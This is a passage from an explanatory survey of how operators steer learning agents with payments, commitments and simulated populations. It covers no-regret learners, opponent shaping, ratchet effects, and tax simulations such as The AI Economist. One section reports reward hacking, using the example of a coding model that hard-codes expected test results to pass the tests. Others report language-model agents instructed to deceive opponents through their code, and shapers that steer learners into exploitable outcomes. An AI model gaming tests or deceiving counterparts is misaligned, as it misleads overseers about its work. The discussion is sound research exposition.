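A larger bonus makes agents comply sooner but costs more in every round, even when everyone complies. The best compromise is a bonus of α = √r. If r = 0.0001, the bonus is 0.01, agents depart from the target in at most 1% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.02.

The average regret of standard learning algorithms falls as 1/√T after T rounds. Both limits then fall as T^(−1/4), so, ignoring constants, they reach 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. The two firms need fewer rounds because cooperating is already strictly better when the other firm cooperates. The operator can therefore leave out the bonus, and both limits fall as T^(−1/2).

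### What the operator can see

Many interactions have several steps, and the operator sees only the path that play took. In a negotiation, for example, it may never learn how a buyer would have answered an offer that the seller didn't make. If the operator could see every agent's full plan, it could steer with payments below a fixed limit, as before. Zhang and colleagues proved that when it sees only the path, no fixed limit on a single payment works for every game.

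The operator has to reward agents for leaving the bad equilibrium without also paying them forever in the good one, which is difficult. Sometimes the only event that distinguishes the two equilibria is rare, so the payment attached to it must be large. If the event happens in one round out of 100 and an agent needs an average incentive of 0.5 per round to change its behaviour, the operator has to promise 50 when it does, even though no payoff in the game exceeds 1.

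Steering is possible again if the largest promised payment can grow with the length of the game, T, roughly as T^(1/8). The operator pays a small bonus when everyone has followed the target, and a large amount to those who followed it when someone else didn't. The average payment then falls slowly, as T^(−1/8). In simulations with a standard game-playing algorithm, promises of at most 8 were usually enough to bring the players to the exact target, so typical cases may need much smaller promises than the theoretical bound.

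### Which outcomes are within reach?

Some good outcomes require agents to coordinate on something random. Suppose two drivers should take different roads and take turns on the faster one. The operator can flip a coin and privately tell each driver which road to take. If following this advice is an equilibrium, the operator can treat "follow the advice" as the target action and apply the same payment rules. Zhang and colleagues showed that such advice lets the operator steer agents to a much larger class of equilibria. They also showed that without advice, vanishing payments can't always steer agents even to an equilibrium in which they randomise independently.

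Steering agents to an outcome that isn't an equilibrium costs more. If a firm could earn 5 by playing safe while the other cooperates, cooperating would cost it 1 every month. The operator would have to pay each firm at least 1 a month for as long as it wanted both to cooperate. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on such permanent payments for two investors who don't know whether conditions are good or bad. The operator does know, and sends them public signals. For some targets, signals aren't enough, even with vanishing payments. Informing the investors before the repeated game starts can still speed up convergence by a constant factor, because they begin closer to the target.

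Low-cost steering therefore selects among outcomes that agents could sustain by themselves. Any other outcome needs a continuing subsidy, because agents have a reason to change their behavior once the subsidy ends.

### Agents with short memories

No-regret learning is a weak assumption in one respect, since it covers many algorithms, but it asks a lot of people. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, point out that an agent usually has to process its whole history carefully to avoid regret, while people give too much weight to recent experience. They study *Markovian agents*, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they now face:

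next policy ~ f(current policy, ordinary rewards + steering payments).

The learning rule f may be random, and agents may adjust together or separately.

Knowing f can make steering much cheaper. Suppose each firm in the example starts with a 50% chance of cooperating and shifts that probability by 5 percentage points a month towards whichever action pays better on average. The promise of 3.1 brings both firms to 80% in six months, at an expected total cost of about 8. The operator can then withdraw the promise, because cooperation now pays better without it and the firms will continue to 100%. The total cost therefore doesn't grow with the length of the game. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can't be guaranteed for no-regret learners in general.

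If the firms moved by only one point a month, the promise would have to last 26 months and would cost about 37. An operator that doesn't know which rule applies can watch how far the firms move in the first month and plan the rest accordingly. Huang and colleagues build this kind of learning into the steering strategy itself. The operator has a finite list of possible learning rules, and looks for a strategy, based on everything seen so far, that maximises the average over the list of

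β × (quality of the agents' final behaviour) − (total payments),

where β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the money. The operator practises on simulations of the listed rules because it has only one attempt with the real agents and can't reset them. For a short list, it keeps track of how likely each rule is. For a long one, it first tries out payments that help to identify the rule and then steers.

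This method fails if the true rule isn't on the list or close to one that is. The operator must also observe the probabilities in the agents' policies, not only their actions. Telling a firm that cooperates 55% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time takes about 400 observed actions, and by then the firm's policy would have changed. The target covers only behaviour at the end of a fixed period. It need not be an equilibrium, so the agents may drift away from it afterwards.

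### Learning what agents want while paying them

In the methods so far, the operator knows the agents' payoffs. Research on *adaptive incentive design* covers cases where the operator doesn't. Suppose a city wants a household to use 8 units of electricity a day. The household would use 10 units without a tax, and a tax of p per unit lowers its use to 10 − p/c, where only the household knows c. The city tries a tax of 1 and the household uses 9.5 units, so c must be 2. The tax that lowers use to 8 units is therefore 4 per unit. The city can also give back a fixed 32 a day, so that the household pays 4 × 8 − 32 = 0 when it uses exactly 8 units.

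If the city didn't know the figure of 10 either, it would have to try at least two tax rates to find both numbers. But every test rate moves the household away from the target. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) handles this conflict by alternating between payments chosen to improve the current estimates and payments that would be best if those estimates were right.

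Their agents affect one another's costs, and the operator knows only the general form of those costs. After t rounds, the error in the operator's estimates falls as t^(−1/2), and the total squared shortfall from the social optimum grows no faster than √t × log t. Ignoring constants, this bound implies that the average squared shortfall per round falls about sevenfold between 10,000 and a million rounds. Vasileiou and colleagues also show that, within a broad class of payment rules that depend only on the agent's own action and achieve the target, a charge proportional to the action plus a fixed sum, like the city's tax and rebate, charges the agent least, whatever it does.

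*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents who share a changing environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. Payments depend on each agent's action and on the state of the environment. The operator learns the agents' preferences from season to season, randomly varying the payments by smaller amounts as it learns. The outcomes approach the social optimum, and the operator's taxes and subsidies cancel out on average. The operator has to know how actions change the environment, which for real pollution may be harder to know than the agents' preferences.

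In both papers, only the operator is still learning. The agents move to the new equilibrium as soon as the operator announces the payments. The assumptions guarantee that there is exactly one equilibrium, so agents can't get stuck in the worse of two, as the two firms could.

### Learn, compute and steer

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies how to steer agents who are still learning when the operator doesn't know their payoffs. The operator knows the rules of the game and its own goal, but it sees only the outcome of each round.

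To find out what an agent wants, the operator offers to pay it for taking one action and observes whether it does. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an action is worth 0.6 less to the agent than its best alternative. The operator first offers 0.25 extra for that action over many rounds, then 0.75 over many more. The agent mostly refuses the first offer and mostly accepts the second, so after allowing for the agent's mistakes, the operator can conclude that the difference is between about 0.17 and 0.83. The operator then repeats the test with two offers inside this range. If an offer is close to the true difference, the agent is almost indifferent and the operator learns little from its choices, so the operator uses two offers spaced so that at most one of them can be that close.

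With several agents, the operator also pays the agents it isn't testing enough to keep their behaviour nearly constant during a test. Greater precision requires longer tests. In the most favourable case with a single agent, the first two tests take 256 rounds each, and the number of rounds per test quadruples whenever the range halves.

The operator uses the estimates to compute which advice would best serve its aim while still being in the agents' interest to follow. It then steers the agents towards that advice with the two payments described earlier, a small one when everyone complies and a large one to those who comply when someone else doesn't. The three activities overlap, since learning rounds continue throughout the game, though less and less often, and the operator keeps improving its advice as the estimates improve.

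Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the actual and intended outcomes and the operator's shortfall from its best achievable result both fall as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average payment falls more slowly, as T^(−1/8). After 100 million rounds, the outcome gap is 0.01, but the average payment is still 0.1, a tenth of the largest payoff in the game. Reducing the payment to 0.01 would take 10^16 rounds. For two agents over 100 million rounds, the formula for the large payment gives 160, so the operator needs large reserves even if it rarely has to use them. Automated bidders in an advertising market might play 100 million rounds, but no group of people will.

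The method also relies on the unusual assumption that agents learn separately in each test, which has its own label, or *context*. Software could be built this way, but a person who has just been paid 0.75 for an action will probably remember it when the next offer is lower, and may wait for a better one. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

In a simulated stag hunt, the players began to follow advice after the first few updates, but the advice took much longer to reach the best outcome because the operator was still learning. The published curves cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out the operator's testing.

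### Shaping another learner without payments

An agent inside the game can also steer another agent, using its own behaviour as the incentive. In *opponent shaping*, a learner accounts for how its current policy changes what the other agent learns next. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their average payoffs, and η the size of a learning step. An ordinary learner improves its payoff as if the other agent's policy were fixed:

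θ₁ ← θ₁ + η × slope in θ₁ of V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

A shaping learner first works out the step the other agent is about to take, and differentiates through it:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η × slope in θ₁ of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × slope in θ₂ of V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 3. Agent 2 cooperates in a share q of the rounds. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability r and otherwise defects, so it cooperates in a share rq of the rounds. Their average payoffs are

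V₁ = (3 − r)q and V₂ = (3r − 1)q.

Both q and r start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. If agent 1 ignores agent 2's learning, it expects that raising r to 0.6 will lower its payoff from 1.25 to 1.20. But agent 2 is about to change q by 0.1 × (3r − 1). With r at 0.5, q rises to 0.55 and agent 1 gets 1.375. With r at 0.6, q rises to 0.58 and agent 1 gets 1.392. The shaping learner therefore returns favours more often to teach the other agent to cooperate.

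In Foerster and colleagues' simulations, two ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting against each other, while two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. The result may be less friendly when only one agent shapes the other's learning. If the updates in the example continue, agent 2 ends up cooperating in 80% of rounds and receives an average payoff of zero.

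LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and a correct guess about how it learns. It also looks only one learning step ahead. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues removed the need for the derivative with model-free opponent shaping. Their shaper plays against a learning opponent from start to finish many times and learns by trial and error how its own behaviour changes what the opponent ends up doing. In 2025, Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi adapted this approach to agents built on language models. These agents could push a learning opponent towards outcomes they could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, and towards cooperation in a stag hunt. The learners were language models too, but the games were small and artificial, and the shaper could practise on its opponents repeatedly, which an operator dealing with people can't do.

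### What the guarantees take for granted

| Method | How the agents behave | What the operator or shaper observes | What it knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to no-regret learners | Average regret vanishes at a known rate | Full plans, or only the path of play | The game and all payoffs |
| Steering Markovian agents | React only to current policy and rewards | Each agent's current policy | The game, and a list that includes the learning rule |
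| Adaptive incentive design | Move at once to the only equilibrium | Actions, with some noise | The general form of the agents' costs |
| Learn, compute and steer | No regret, with separate learning in each context | How each round ends | The rules of the game and limits on regret |
| Opponent shaping (LOLA) | Take small steps that raise their own payoff | The other agent's parameters, or an estimate | Both payoff functions |

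The payment methods also require the operator to keep its promises. If it failed to pay the first firm that cooperated alone, that firm would earn 0 and learn to play safe. Agents that learn only from what they receive don't have to trust the operator in advance, but they have to try the action before they can learn from the payment. Agents that respond to announced payments can react sooner if they believe the announcement.

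The evidence that steering works comes from proofs and from simulated players of stag hunts, simplified poker and pollution games. The Kenyan phone experiment paid real people to change their behaviour, but it paid each person separately, so it doesn't show whether temporary payments can move a group from one lasting outcome to another. The simulated players also had no reason to suspect they were being steered. A person who noticed that the operator pays more when others misbehave might arrange for the misbehaviour to continue.

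## What if the agents look ahead and try to shape the policy?

Most of the models so far assume that agents are *myopic*, meaning that they do whatever gives them the best result under the current policy. An agent who expects the operator to learn from her behaviour and judge her again may instead accept a worse result now so that the operator later chooses a policy that suits her better.

Work targets are a familiar example. Suppose a worker makes 100 units a year without strain, and the effort of making x more is as bad for her as losing ½x² in pay. Her pay rises by 10 for every unit above her target and falls by 10 for every unit below it. The target is 100 in the first year. In the second year, which is her last, the firm sets it equal to her first-year output.

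If the job lasted one year, she would make 110 units, because the eleventh extra unit would take more effort than the bonus is worth. But in a two-year job, each extra unit in the first year also raises the next target by one, which costs her 10 in the second year.

| First-year output | Gain in year 1 | Target in year 2 | Gain in year 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50 | 110 | −50 | 0 |
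| 105 | 37.5 | 105 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

She therefore makes 100 units in the first year and 110 in the second, when her output no longer affects a future target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A firm that judged by her first-year output would underestimate how much she can comfortably make.

How much she holds back depends on her patience and on how much the firm raises the target in response. If she gives next year's gains a weight of δ relative to this year's, and the firm adds a share λ of her extra output to the target, she makes 10(1 − λδ) extra units in the first year. If the firm adds only half of her extra output and she values both years equally, she makes 105 units.

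### Learning more slowly

An operator can also reduce this incentive by waiting before it uses what it has learned. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses an operator that announces how it will learn and then meets the same agent in many rounds. The agent is impatient or may not take part in later rounds, so each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by γ, as in reinforcement learning.

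Suppose that nothing the agent does affects the policy until D rounds later. If her payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, the most she can gain by misleading the operator is worth

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

She won't give up more than this today, so she behaves almost myopically if the delay is long enough. Keeping her sacrifice below 0.1 takes a delay of 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 688 rounds with γ = 0.99. If each round is a week, the first delay is less than a year and the second is about 13 years.

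The operator still has to allow for small distortions. For example, a seller might want to learn how much a returning customer would pay, knowing only that the amount is between 0 and 1. The seller could try a price of 0.5, then raise it if she buys and lower it if she doesn't. A myopic customer who values the product at 0.7 would buy at 0.5, but a patient one might refuse, hoping the seller will try 0.25 next.

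In Haghtalab and colleagues' method, the seller tests a price once, then charges a low, safe price for many rounds before acting on the customer's response. A customer who refuses a good purchase misses out on it and gets a lower price only much later. When the seller narrows its estimate of what the item is worth to her, it leaves a margin in case her response was slightly misleading. The seller keeps earning money during the wait, so the customer's patience adds a roughly fixed amount to the seller's total loss, however long the relationship lasts.

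Patience is more expensive for the operator in strategic classification. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the operator's average excess loss after T rounds falls as

(T_γ/T)^(1/4), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ).

T_γ measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so the same guarantee takes about ten times as many rounds with the more patient agent. The operator also has to know γ to choose the delay, although Haghtalab and colleagues found methods that don't require knowing γ for pricing and for some security problems.

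Their example of a far-sighted agent in classification is a tutoring school that prepares students for an exam every year. Such a school may have enough students to influence the next exam. A borrower who applies to a large bank twice in her life has almost no effect on its next policy, so the bank can usually treat her as myopic. The theory also leaves out that delay makes a bank slower to notice a new kind of fraud, because the bank ignores recent records.

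### Do people try to train their recommendations?

On a recommendation platform, even one person can have a lot of influence over what the platform shows her, because it learns her tastes from her own clicks. She may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she expects the platform to show her mostly cat videos afterwards.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed the results of 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

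The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. In reality, the player chose songs at random in both sessions, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from better or worse recommendations.

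| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised recommendations, compared with no promise | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Told that likes matter, compared with told nothing | +2.9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Told that listening time matters, compared with told nothing | −3.0 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The second group also seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

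The promise of recommendations is the better test of whether people look ahead. Participants who were promised them listened to each song for less time, which fits the idea that they gave up some enjoyment to tell the algorithm more. They also clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, so they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the promise may also have made them more interested in the task.

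One result fits the theory less well. If people respond to information about the algorithm to get better recommendations, that information should affect those who expect recommendations more strongly, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people may have learned from real platforms that likes matter most, and so used likes more when they had something to gain.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants clearly described trying to influence the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. The survey and the experiment are good evidence that people sometimes act with future recommendations in mind. They don't show how much this distorts the data of a real platform, where people listen for years rather than ten minutes. A platform that changes which signals its algorithm uses should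 still expect the meaning of a like to change.

### Acting together

When a platform learns one policy for everyone, a single user can hardly influence it, but an organised group may be able to. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised this as *algorithmic collective action*, in which users coordinate changes to their data to steer what the platform learns.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) describes the basic set-up. If a group makes up a share α of the population, the platform trains on a mixture:

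(1 − α) × ordinary data + α × the group's edited data.

Suppose a music platform recommends song B after song A if more than half the people who played A liked B. Among ordinary users, 1% play A, and 10% of those like B. A group of fans then all agree to play A and like B. The group needs to make up only about 0.8% of all users to get B recommended, because it has to outweigh only the few others who play A. If 20% of ordinary users played A, the group would need to be about 14% of all users.

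The group's power therefore depends on its share of the relevant data, which it can increase by choosing a rare signal. But a rare signal changes the recommendation for few people, and the platform could notice the suspicious records and remove them. Free-riding is another difficulty, as *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes in its account of later research. A fan of B benefits from the campaign whether or not she takes part, so she may leave the work to others. The same account adds that success also depends on the platform's learning algorithm.

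Several groups may try to influence the same policy. If a rival group with 0.4% of users plays A and dislikes B, the fans need about 1.2% of users instead of 0.8%. Neither group may know how large the other is. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a group's success that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and strategies. The limits held for classifiers trained on edited synthetic data and edited US Census data. These tests check the theory of what a coordinated group could achieve, but don't show whether thousands of people would follow the plan.

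### Promises the operator would rather break

The firm in the first example could try to stop its worker from holding back by promising not to raise the target. Suppose each extra unit is worth 15 to the firm. If the worker believes the promise and the firm keeps it, she makes 110 units in both years and the firm gains 100 in total after paying her bonuses.

But once the first year is over, the firm would gain more by breaking its promise. If it raises the target to 110, she still makes 110 units in the second year, because each unit still changes her pay by 10. The firm no longer owes her a bonus, so its total gain is 200. If she expects this, she makes only 100 units in the first year, and the firm gains 50 over the two years.

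A plan is *time-inconsistent* if an operator that reconsidered it later would choose something different for the time remaining. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams there, but once people have built houses, protecting them may be the best choice. People who foresee this will build, and the government ends up paying for dams it wanted to avoid. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy anew each time.

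This creates a problem for any response model that takes the announced policy as given. In the example, such a model would predict a first-year output of 110, but the worker will make only 100. Lucas hoped to forecast responses only under fixed rules, and publishing a rule doesn't stop the operator from changing it later. To predict how people will respond, an analyst also has to ask whether the operator will have a reason to keep the rule or will be forced to by a law or contract.

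Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example in which commitment is valuable but fragile. An operator chooses between rules A and B, and an agent chooses between actions X and Y. The agent gets 1 for matching X with A or Y with B, and otherwise gets nothing. These are the operator's payoffs:

| | Agent chooses X | Agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2 | 4 |
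| Rule B | 1 | 3 |

Rule A is always better for the operator, so without commitment the operator chooses A, the agent chooses X, and the operator gets 2. If the operator commits to choosing A with a probability just under one half, the agent chooses Y and the operator gets almost 3.5. Once the agent has chosen Y, the operator would prefer to use A for certain and get 4, so the agent must be able to trust the commitment.

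The operator must also predict the agent's reply precisely. If the operator chooses A slightly more than half the time, the agent switches to X and the operator's payoff falls to about 1.5. An operator unsure of the agent's payoffs would be safer choosing A less often, though its payoff would be a little lower.

### Can a wrong prediction lead to a better result?

An operator that revises its plan along the way may not get the best result, even with a correct model of how an agent responds. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, first circulated in 2025 and later revised) studies an operator that plans using its belief about how an agent will respond, then updates that belief and plans again partway through. The agent's way of responding never changes.

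In one of their examples, the operator and the agent both act to bring a quantity towards zero over five steps, and the operator makes a new plan after three. An operator that correctly estimates the agent's cost of effort has a total cost of 1,494. If it estimates about half the true value, its total cost is 1,391. The mistaken operator expects the agent to do more, so it does less itself. The agent then makes up part of the difference, which saves the operator effort.

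If the operator kept its original plan to the end, no wrong belief could lead to a lower cost than the correct one. This guarantee fails here because the operator chose its first moves as part of a plan it later abandoned. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also found examples where a wrong belief helped an operator that could react to the current situation at every step.

They then simulated a robot trying to avoid a person who was following, avoiding or ignoring it. In 1,000 runs for each comparison, a wrong belief sometimes gave the lowest cost when the person was following or avoiding the robot. On average, though, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost, and wrong beliefs often led to much higher costs. An operator therefore has little reason to prefer a wrong model, but it can't reliably judge its model from one interaction alone.

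### Commitments written in code

Software agents can make some commitments easier to check by showing each other the programs that will act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents play repeated games this way. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous round and then wrote its own. It could therefore consider how its code would influence what its opponent wrote next.

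The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents when useful, including through the appearance of their code. Only these agents used feints, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. The games were simple, and all the agents used the same language model, so the result may not apply to other settings.

A program commits an agent only while the agent can't replace it, which in these games meant a single round. The other side also has to understand the program. In a separate test, language models read programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate on all ten moves against a cooperative opponent. The best model was correct about 88% of the time.

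### When the agent is a trained AI system

AI developers face a similar problem when they choose how to score a model during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model* that scores new answers. The developer then trains the original model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

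Garrido-Merchán describes this as a Stackelberg game. The developer moves first by choosing the reward model and the size of the penalty, and the training process then produces a policy that scores well under them. *Reward hacking* occurs when the trained system earns a high score in a way the developer didn't want. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor exploiting a badly written contract.

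Suppose a coding model can give two answers to a problem. An honest attempt passes six of ten tests and scores 0.6. A program that simply stores the expected results passes all ten and scores 1, but is useless for anything else. Before training, the model gives the second answer 1% of the time. Under the usual form of the penalty, the best reply gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(score/β),

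where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the model gives the useless answer 7% of the time. This rises to 36% when β is 0.1, and to 97% when β is 0.05.

A stronger penalty limits the hacking, but it also limits the improvement the developer wants. Changing the score is more effective. If the developer adds tests that the model can't see, and the useless answer then scores 0, training makes that answer rarer than it was at the start for any β.

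Reward hacking doesn't require the system to look ahead as the worker did. In this example, training only has to make high-scoring answers more common. If the developer corrects the score and retrains the model, that starts another round of policy and response, in which training may reinforce answers that exploit a different weakness in the score.

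## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

An operator can try a thousand policies on *simulated agents*, computer programs that choose how to react to each policy, to find out which works best. It can't test that many on real people, who could lose loans or pay ruinous taxes in the process. A simulation can also handle reactions that are too complex for a formula, such as when one worker's response to a tax changes the prices that other workers face.

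Trying more policies doesn't make up for a poor simulation. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulation's error for each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy that looks best will seem about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million policies, the exaggeration grows to about 4.9 points.

### Two learners at different speeds

Most of these simulations nest one learning loop inside another. In the inner loop, the agents adapt to the current policy. In the outer loop, a learner often called the *planner* measures the result, changes the policy and lets the agents adapt again. The planner is the leader in a Stackelberg game, so it has to judge each policy by what happens after the agents have adapted.

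A planner that sets taxes must learn more slowly than the workers it taxes, so that it measures revenue after they have adjusted. Suppose that workers facing a tax rate τ eventually settle at an income of 100 × (1 − τ). Revenue is highest at a rate of 50%, where it is 25. If the planner raises the rate from 20% to 60% and measures revenue immediately, workers still earn 80 and revenue jumps from 16 to 48. Once they have cut their hours, they earn 40 and revenue falls to 24. A planner that never waited for workers to adjust would keep raising the rate until it reached 100% and nobody worked. It would then collect nothing at any rate it tried, unless it waited for people to start working again.

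### Taxes in a simulated economy

The best-known early example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University. It simulates a small economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some agents earn more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and it shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner and the agents all learn through reinforcement learning.

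The agents first learned to work without taxes, then faced random ones, and the planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because the agents hadn't yet learned to work well and so their behaviour was a misleading guide to each tax's effects.

The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at a given income to

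(1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e).

G is the value the government places on extra money for people above that income, and a describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. The *elasticity* e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra pound rises by 1%.

In an economy where agents only choose how much to work, the planner's taxes matched the formula's. In the building economy with four agents, the planner's taxes did 8% better than the formula's on a measure of welfare that favours the poor, and 12% better on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

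The formula did worse because it assumes that people react independently. When the planner taxed the best builder more heavily, he bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less too. An ordinary regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If G is 0 and a is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's tax rate from 36% to 14%. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing elasticity in the formula, so their planner's advantage doesn't come from a badly chosen elasticity.

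The agents also learned to game the tax system by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others, which moved more of it into brackets with low rates. But they couldn't hide income, and they always tried to maximise their own utility. *The AI Economist* therefore shows what a policy does to a few rational agents with a fixed list of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no responses outside that list. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declines to endorse its simulated policies for real use.

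*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported the only test on people. In simulation, the learned policy achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the Saez formula. Part of this advantage disappeared when paid online workers played the game. The trade-off was then only similar to the formula's, although welfare weighted towards the poor was higher.

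### Training on imitations, testing on people

Simulated agents can instead copy how people play. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to design a rule for sharing money. In each of ten rounds, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule determined each player's share. One player started every round with ten coins, while the others started with between two and ten each.

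The researchers recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes, then trained a planner to win the votes of these imitations. New groups of people played under the planner's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Vote for the planner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
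| Libertarian | By the amount each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of her own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational agents | Mostly to the poorer players when players started unequal | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | As each referee chose | 63.3% |

The comparisons with the first three rules involved 2,508 participants, and those with the rational planner and the referees involved 736 and 244, respectively. The planner's rule did not clearly beat the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where three players had two or four coins each and the fourth had ten. It got 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

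The vote against the rational planner is the most informative result for building a response model, because the two planners differed only in the agents they had trained on. The rational planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich player. Real people in the rich player's position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four players started with the same amount, the two planners did equally well, so imitating people mattered only where they behaved differently from the rational model.

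*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) then studies a harder problem, in which the current policy affects how many resources are available later. A planner hands out units from a pool of 200 to four players, who can keep them or give some back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and the game ends if the pool is empty. Sharing equally encourages players to take units without giving any back, while sharing in proportion to what each player gave back before permanently excludes anyone who once gives nothing.

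In an experiment with 640 people, players under the trained planner took home about 150% more than under the proportional rule, which was the best of three simple rules. Their gains were also more equal. The *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was a little over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under the proportional rule. The planner cut off players who gave nothing back, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then tempted them back with a generous offer.

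The researchers turned this behaviour into a rule they could explain to players. It shares a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool R equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 180 units, only about 10% is shared equally. Simulations with the imitation players, which had never seen this rule, correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the trained planner. In a later experiment, human players earned slightly more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule, but they found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

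This is the strongest evidence that a simulation can predict people's reactions to a new policy. The project had 4,952 participants in total, and the simulation predicted outcomes that the imitations couldn't have copied. One reason it worked is that the imitations learned from people who had played under many randomly chosen rules, so their data included reactions to different policies, which a lender's ordinary records lack.

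The setting also greatly favoured the imitations. They predicted the same short game, played by the same kind of online participant for modest pay, and the new rule blended two they had been trained on. People had no way to trade, talk or leave for another game. All four players drew on one pool, whereas real resources are often local and overlapping. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) calls it an open question whether a learned policy can sustain cooperation in such networks.

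### Workers played by a language model

Imitation players need hundreds of recorded games, which don't exist for most policies. Language models seem to avoid this problem, because a researcher can describe a person in words and ask the model what that person would do.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers this way, all run on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker had a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a short biography, or *persona*. At every step, the workers chose their weekly hours. A planner, also run on Llama 3.1 8B, could move the rate in each tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points at the start of each tax year. A run lasted 3,000 steps, with 128 steps in a tax year, so the planner set taxes about 23 times.

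They also varied the length of the tax year, which shows how much the planner gains from waiting.

| Steps in a tax year | Welfare, as a share of the best achievable |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
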